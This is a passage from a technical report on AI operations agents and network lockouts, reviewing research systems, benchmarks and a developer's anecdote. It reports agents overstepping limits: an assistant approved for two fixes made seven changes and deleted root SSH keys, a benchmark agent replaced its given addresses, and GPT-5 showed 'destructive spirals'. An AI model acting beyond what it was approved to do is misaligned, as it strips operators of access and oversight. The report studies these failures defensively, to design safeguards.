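The new configuration may also be safe once complete but unsafe partway through. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* points out that the required properties have to hold during a rollout as well as at the end. A check of the final state alone would pass the two firewall commands that lock out an administrator when she types them in the wrong order, so the program has to check the state after each command.

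A single simulation also covers only one set of working links and one set of routes from outside. Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026), in *Self-evolving network verifiers*, note that it can't show whether the network would stay correct if a link failed or a neighbouring network announced different routes. Optus lost its network after routes arrived over an unusual link. Symbolic verifiers avoid this limitation by representing all possible failures and announcements in one set of equations.

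### Dependencies nobody listed

The check can miss a lockout if its list of dependencies is incomplete. If Facebook had listed its out-of-band network but left out the DNS names that network reportedly needed, the check would have counted that path as safe. Cloud customers have more trouble making a complete list because, as *Rollback Mechanisms for Cloud Management APIs Using AI Planning* observes, they can see only part of the platform they rent.

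Testing a backup access path with the ordinary services blocked, as in Meta's BellJar, will reveal many dependencies missing from the list. For changes to central systems, a company can also require two access paths that would survive the change and share no listed dependencies, so that one forgotten dependency is less likely to disable both.

Some dependencies will remain hidden, so the operator should make a risky change at one site first, with a timed rollback running on the device. If the device doesn't support timed rollbacks, someone should be standing next to it.

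### Safe changes that lock everyone out together

Suppose one engineer in the data centre example switches off the VPN for maintenance, which is safe because the emergency path works. That morning, her colleague checked his plan to replace the console server and found it safe because the VPN was working. If he replaces it while the VPN is off, nobody can get in.

Weber and colleagues' checker guarantees that if each command in a sequence can be undone, the whole sequence can be too. Daum and colleagues prove a similar result, and their version makes clear that each action must be undoable in every state that can occur. Replacing the console server can be undone in the morning's state, but not after the VPN is gone.

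The simplest solution is to run the check again immediately before each change and allow only one change at a time. If several changes have to overlap, the checker can assume that everything they might break is already broken and that nothing they might repair is working yet. A path that survives under those assumptions will survive whatever order the changes run in. This will block some harmless combinations, but it takes only one test, while testing every combination of finished and unfinished work would take 1,024 tests for ten changes. Engineers can run the changes in a blocked combination one at a time.

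### Read-only commands that change something

A checker that skips commands labelled "read-only" saves time, but it would have skipped Facebook's capacity check if someone had labelled it that way. Waghmare and Sufi give two smaller examples. A database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes the database. The browser tool `browser_find` searches a page, but one of its options specifies an output file. The AI assistant in their review overlooked that option and proposed classifying the tool as "changes nothing".

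Their registry includes 292 tools labeled read-only. They placed 12 of these in a class with effects, including 10 in R4. These are draft ratings, and R4 also covers sending information to outsiders, so the numbers don't measure how often such tools alter a system.

Running a measurement through a login that can't make changes is safer than relying on a label that marks it as read-only, because the target will reject any command that would change something. If the measurement needs permission to make changes, it should go through the full check.

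### Uncertain outcomes

A router upgrade may succeed or leave the router unable to start, so the check has to find a surviving access path for each outcome. If the upgrade succeeds, engineers can use the VPN, but if it fails, they need the console and a copy of the old software on the router. A check that considered only success would approve the upgrade even if both were missing.

Some actions have no guaranteed undo, or only one that might take unlimited retries. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an AI agent ask a person before taking such an action. Approval alone doesn't provide a way back in, so the person should also have a tested console open or someone at the site before the change begins.

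### Bugs in the checker

Facebook had a tool that should have stopped the October 2021 command, but a bug let it through. Network simulators are especially prone to errors because they have to imitate other companies' software. According to Protogeros and colleagues, routers depart from the published standards, their documentation is incomplete, and their behaviour can change even with minor updates.

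To keep up, they had AI coding agents extend a small verifier. One agent wrote the new code and another invented test networks. For each network, the system compared the verifier's answer with the answer from Batfish or from real routing software running on simulated routers. Adding each of three routing features cost $19 to $42.

In one case, the agents first followed a published standard for choosing between routes, but the reference program compared two of the routes' properties in the opposite order. The agents noticed only when a test gave the wrong result. New tests also exposed errors in versions of the verifier that had passed every earlier test. Each final version passed all of its tests, which numbered between 544 and 648, though Protogeros and colleagues caution that errors may remain in untested cases.

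A correct verifier can also be too slow. One agent's version couldn't finish a query about 18 routers within 20 minutes, while another's took 0.16 seconds. Engineers would probably skip a check that long during an outage. The first agent cut the time to 0.4 seconds after it was told to make its version scale.

For the most dangerous changes, a company can test the new configuration on simulated routers that run the manufacturer's own software, which avoids the mistakes a hand-written model might contain. If the checker crashes or can't finish, the system should block the change unless someone overrides it in an emergency. A change that passes should still have a timed rollback where possible, in case the checker was wrong.

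## What AI operations agents check, and what tests of them show

Developers of AI operations agents have tried several ways to stop an agent from making an outage worse. Most of their checks and tests measure whether customers' services stay healthy, which is little evidence of whether anyone can still log in.

### Who loses access

An agent often depends on more connections than a human operator does. It needs a session to the systems it manages, its own login and, usually, a link to the computers that run its AI model. If the agent runs inside a company's network and the model runs elsewhere, a firewall rule that blocks outgoing traffic stops the agent partway through a job, even though its commands could still reach the servers inside the network.

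The same change can also stop the agent from asking for help. If an agent reports through the company's chat service and the change makes that service unreachable, the agent can't tell engineers what it did. An agent can also run a dozen commands before anyone reads the first alert, so a person watching has little chance to interrupt.

What happens next depends on who still has a working access path:

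| Who loses access | Example | Who can undo the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the agent | It limits SSH to the engineers' addresses and leaves out its own | An engineer who knows what the agent did |
| Only the people | It disables single sign-on but keeps its own access key | The agent, if people can still give it instructions |
| Both | It cuts the only route to a data centre | Someone at the site |

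If only the agent loses access, an engineer has to work out what the agent changed and finish the job.

A lockout that affects only people is harder to detect because an agent that tests its own connection after the change will find nothing wrong. The engineers then depend on the agent to let them back in, but they may normally give it instructions through a web page that requires single sign-on. If the agent is also misbehaving, they may have no way to stop it.

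### STRATUS and its undo agent

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a repair system around the ability to undo mistakes. It divides the work among four agents, which detect faults, diagnose them, repair them and undo failed repairs. Only the repair and undo agents can change anything, and they never work at the same time. A repair goes as follows:

1. The repair agent records the state of the system and how severe the fault is.
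2. It runs a plan of up to 20 commands.
3. It measures the severity again.
4. If the severity is the same or lower, the changes stay. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

The severity score is a weighted sum of the number of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If a bad repair raises it from 15 to 30, for example, the undo agent brings it back to 15. Chen and colleagues call this rule transactional no-regression and prove that, under it, the severity after each completed or undone repair is never higher than it was when the agents started.

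The proof assumes that an undo always restores the recorded state exactly, even after a crash that makes the whole system unavailable. But the undo agent sends ordinary Kubernetes commands, which need a network route, a valid login and a working control plane. In an outage like OpenAI's in December 2024, those commands would have to go through the overloaded control plane.

Chen and colleagues enforce part of this assumption in software. STRATUS rejects any action that has no matching undo, and it replaces file deletions with moves to a backup disk. These measures ensure that an undo exists, but not that the agent can carry it out. STRATUS's list of blocked commands has no rule about preserving operators' access. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that providing a perfect undo for every possible change remains difficult.

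The severity score has a similar gap. Suppose that while repairing a service, the agent removes the engineers' permission to administer the cluster. This causes no alerts, broken commitments or unhealthy machines, so the score doesn't rise and the change stays in place under the rule.

STRATUS solved more problems in tests when it undid failed repairs before retrying. With OpenAI's GPT-4o model, it solved 9 of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud faults, but only 3 when Chen and colleagues let it retry without undoing its failed attempts. The next-best agent solved 6.

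On a second set of 18 problems, ITBench, it solved 9 with or without the undo agent. In 8 of the problems, restarting the failed programs was enough because the simulated fault did not return. Chen and colleagues note that restarting might not fix real faults, such as a wrong setting that remains after the restart. Neither set of results shows what happens when the undo commands can't reach the system.

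An agent can also get stuck without any change to the network, because some commands open an editor or a shell and wait for someone to type. STRATUS blocks these commands. About one in ten of the commands it ran with GPT-4o would otherwise have caused a hang.

### GuardedAct's formula

GuardedAct, which Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, estimates the damage before an action runs. An AI model proposes actions of five types, and the system tries each one on a simplified copy of the company's services. This gives the action's blast radius, a measure of how much it would disrupt the service it targets and those connected to it. GuardedAct then calculates a "rollback confidence":

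RC = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

Here *B* is the action's blast radius, *Bmax* is the largest blast radius among the actions proposed for the same incident, and *r* is a rating from 0 to 1 of how easily someone can reverse that type of action. By default, an action that scores at least 0.6 runs automatically, and anything lower goes to a person.

*B* can't be larger than *Bmax*, so the score can't fall below *r*:

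| Action | *r*, which is also the lowest possible score | Runs automatically if *B* / *Bmax* is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | Any value |
| Rate limiting | 0.45 | At most 0.73 |
| Traffic shifting | 0.30 | At most 0.57 |
| Draining a service | 0.20 | At most 0.50 |
| Restart | 0.10 | At most 0.44 |

Even the most disruptive configuration rollback scores 1 − 1 × 0.10 = 0.90, so every rollback runs without a person's approval. Cai and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, and none would have stopped a rollback.

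Restoring an old configuration can remove settings operators now need. Suppose a company moves its engineers to a new VPN on Monday and adds the VPN's addresses to its firewall. On Tuesday, an agent restores last week's configuration to fix an unrelated fault, and the engineers lose access. Customers notice nothing, so the estimated blast radius is zero. If another proposed action has a larger one, the rollback scores 1, the highest possible.

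GuardedAct has no clear second safeguard against this. It labels each action as low, medium or high risk, but the published decision rule uses only the rollback confidence. Cai and colleagues write that the simulation checks in advance whether a rollback is feasible, but they don't explain how. The simulation records delays, errors and the amount of traffic handled, and none of these would reveal that an engineer can't log in.

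Another problem with dividing by *Bmax* is that an action's score depends on what else the model proposes. If a restart is the only proposal, it scores 0.10 and goes to a person, however harmless it is. If the model also proposes something three times as disruptive, the same restart scores 1 − (1/3) × 0.90 = 0.70 and runs automatically.

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct in 500 trials with five kinds of fault, such as a memory leak and a slow network link. It restored service 87.4 percent of the time, compared with 64.0 percent when the AI model acted directly. The share of healthy services that the repairs damaged fell from 25.6 to 5.2 percent. When GuardedAct tried to reverse a failed repair, the reversal also failed 10 percent of the time, even though none of the five faults targeted operators' access.

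When a formula combines several risks into one number, a low risk of one kind can hide a high risk of another. In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) set separate limits for blast radius, reversibility and the model's uncertainty, and an action that exceeds any limit can't run automatically. They also predict reversibility from the system's state and records of past rollbacks, instead of giving each type of action a fixed number. In their tests, 11.2 percent of repairs failed or made matters worse, compared with 18.3 percent for a fixed list of standard repairs.

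Operators' access could be another such limit, which no other score could outweigh. Records of past rollbacks would be a poor guide to whether an action threatens that access unless they included lockouts. Dai and colleagues ran each action on a separate copy of the system and then reset the copy, so the reset would have undone any lockout.

### Restricting what an agent can do

A company can prevent some lockouts by never giving the agent the commands that cause them. *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a system that limits agents to seven actions, such as restarting a service, diverting its traffic or restoring an earlier configuration. For each action, the system specifies how to reverse it or whether it is safe to repeat. A small trusted program checks the agent's plan and carries it out, and a person must give emergency approval for any irreversible action.

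None of the seven actions edits a firewall rule, a login or a DNS record. That restriction probably does more to prevent lockouts than any of the scores, though restoring an earlier configuration could still cause a lockout.

The protection weakens if a company adds more actions, as Bindschaedler allows. One of his examples is a DNS update. The obvious way to reverse it is to restore the old record, but the trusted program can't deliver that reversal if it finds the server through the name that the update removed. When a reversal fails, the program records the failure and alerts the operators, which helps only if the alert can reach them.

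In tests on a small social-network application, an agent with unrestricted tools caused harm in 90 percent of 30 incidents, while restricted agents caused none in 80 incidents. Harm meant the service became at least 10 percent slower or more error-prone for more than 30 seconds, so an agent that locked out every engineer without affecting customers would have counted as harmless.

Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) pay more attention to access in *SENTINEL-RL*. Their system helps security staff contain intruders by disconnecting machines or disabling accounts, either of which can lock out the staff too. It is designed to test each measure in a simulated network first, to catch mistakes such as quarantining the only working DNS server or cutting off the login service. The agent must also write a script to reverse each action, and staff can run that script with one click from the incident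 ticket.

Vallabhaneni and colleagues report no tests of the simulated network or the reversal scripts. They measured how accurately the system detected intruders and how quickly it produced a recommendation (a median of 6.3 seconds). The part they trained could only gather evidence and give a verdict, so it never disconnected anything.

The description of human approval is also inconsistent. In one place, every change to the infrastructure needs a person's approval, but in another, reversible changes run automatically after a second AI agent reviews them. A one-click reversal would be useless if the original action had cut off the login that staff need to open the ticket.

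### Benchmarks for configuring networks

Benchmarks in which agents configure routers seem more likely to reveal lockouts, since a bad routing command can easily cause one. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses 480 tasks, created from 96 templates and run on simulated networks with router makers' own software. An agent has 20 turns to inspect, change and test the network before hidden tests check the result. The best agent, which used a DeepSeek model, passed 85.2 percent of the tasks.

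The hidden tests check only what each task asks for. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass while breaking connections elsewhere in the network, and that the benchmark doesn't cover rollback procedures.

Some of the mistakes agents made in the benchmark would be more serious on a live network. In one task, an agent ignored the addresses in its instructions and replaced them with its own scheme, which was reasonable in itself. The only consequence in the benchmark was some failed tests, but on a live network anyone using the old addresses to manage the routers would have lost access.

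Another agent added a routing rule that silently replaced one it had added earlier. It found the mistake by reading the router's configuration and then corrected it, which it couldn't have done if the new rule had cut its connection.

*NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) examines how agents behave when a task goes badly. On five tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 did best but succeeded in only 24.0 percent of its runs. In 38.7 percent, it showed signs of what the paper calls a meltdown. The main sign was a "destructive spiral", in which at least three of five consecutive commands were destructive.

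NetAgentBench sends the agent's commands to the routers through Docker, the software that runs the routers, rather than through the network the agent is configuring. The agent can therefore delete every route and still send its next command, whereas on a real network a destructive spiral might end when a command disconnects the agent. The benchmark's score does not measure whether an operator could still reach the routers.

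Twabi and colleagues test whether an agent's solution still works when they run its commands a second time. Their example is a command that stops a router from exchanging routes on all its connections, followed by one that resumes the exchange on a single connection. Running the pair again can briefly interrupt the exchange on that connection. If the agent reached the router through those routes, it might lose access before it could send the second command, like the administrator who blocks all traffic before allowing SSH.

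A third benchmark comes closest to measuring lost access. Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, gave agents 231 broken configurations, some for networks with hundreds of devices. Each agent edits an offline copy, and Batfish, the network simulator, then checks which of the network's requirements the new version meets. The results give two scores:

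Fix score = fixed / (fixed + still broken + newly broken)

Regression = newly broken / (fixed + still broken + newly broken)

If one requirement is that the operations centre can reach every router, an agent that breaks this connection gets a worse score, but every requirement counts equally. Suppose an agent fixes 49 broken connections and breaks a working one that was the only management route. Its fix score is 98 percent and its regression score is only 2 percent. A stricter measure counts a repair as successful only if it breaks nothing, which would catch this mistake if the requirements included the management route. Like other reachability checks, neither measure covers logins or permissions.

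When GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, could consult Batfish while it worked, its regression score fell from 4.4 to 1.3 percent. Its fix score also fell, from 45.2 to 40.8 percent, perhaps because Batfish's warnings made it more cautious. Experimenting on an offline copy also keeps an agent from disconnecting itself.

Newer models outperform GPT-4o and GPT-5, so the success rates in these studies probably understate what current agents can do. But a higher score on the same tests wouldn't show that an agent avoids lockouts.

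*UndoBench* (2026) tests how agents recover from faults partway through a job. In one of its examples, a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent sees only a timeout. An agent whose connection times out after it sends a firewall command faces similar uncertainty, because the command may never have arrived, or it may have worked and blocked the reply.

A direct test of lockouts would make each agent connect through the network it is changing. After every task, the testers would try to log in from outside, once as the agent and once as an engineer. They would also check whether the agent had set up a way to restore access before it made the change. Some tasks should require a change to the access path, or an agent could get a perfect score by refusing to change the firewall.

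### An audit that became a lockout

*My AI Locked Me Out of My Own Server*, by rentierdigital, is a developer's account of being locked out by an AI assistant. This single account is undated and has no outside confirmation, so it is weak evidence of how often such lockouts happen. The better-documented lockouts at Google Cloud in 2019 and Datadog in 2023 involved conventional automation, not AI agents.

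The developer asked the assistant to audit a rented server. The assistant reported seven problems, and the developer approved fixes for two of them: switching off an SSH feature and stopping a program that used too much memory. Within thirty seconds, the assistant had made seven changes. It deleted the root account's SSH keys, put settings in the wrong part of the SSH configuration file and restarted the SSH server, which then failed to start because of the errors in the file.

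The developer and the assistant had both lost SSH access, but the assistant could still help because it didn't depend on the server to run. It used an automation program on the server, still reachable through a web page, to find the errors and write a script to fix them. It couldn't run the script without administrator access.

The hosting company's console offered another way in, but the developer had never tested it, and it garbled everything they typed. The assistant eventually wrote a program that sent the right characters to the console directly. The fix ran, and SSH worked again after about two hours.

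The developer blamed the wording of the request for not limiting the assistant to the two approved changes. A clearer request might have helped, but the assistant also had permission to change anything on the server, so nothing outside the conversation enforced that limit. The developer has since given it a standing instruction never to modify SSH directly. Removing its permission to do so would be safer, because an agent can misread or ignore an instruction.

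### What an agent needs before it changes an access path

An agent that is only looking for faults needs a login that can read settings but not change them. If it finds a problem whose solution involves a firewall, route, login or DNS record, a separate program should make the change. Suppose the agent wants to block an attacker at a router:

1. The agent writes out the exact change and the command that would undo it.
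2. The separate program checks that the engineers and the agent would each still have a tested way to reach the router.
3. It sends the change and the undo command to the engineer on call, over a channel that doesn't depend on the company's network, DNS or single sign-on.
4. If the engineer approves, the program starts a rollback timer on the router and makes only the approved change.
5. The engineer opens a new connection in the usual way, and a program outside the network does the same with the agent's login.
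6. The engineer confirms the change only if both connections work.

The agent has to send the engineer the undo command before making the change, because it may be unable to send it afterwards. The agent should also send regular signals to a monitor outside the network, which alerts the engineer if the signals stop.

The agent shouldn't be able to change its own permissions, the break-glass accounts, the console servers or the channel it uses to ask for help. It also shouldn't be able to cancel a rollback timer, because it might mistake the pending rollback for a fault. If a company runs several agents, the separate program should make only one access change at a time, because two changes that are each safe alone can lock everyone out when combined.

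Sometimes an attack will start at 3 a.m. and the engineer on call does not answer, so the company should decide in advance what the agent may do alone. For example, it could let the agent block a single outside address for a few minutes if no engineer or management system uses that address. Anything broader should wait while the agent calls a second engineer.

Engineers also need a way to stop the agent when their ordinary logins have failed, such as a break-glass account that can disable the agent's credentials. But if the agent has locked out everyone else, its login may be the last remote way in, so engineers should have the agent restore their access before they disable its credentials, unless it is still doing damage.
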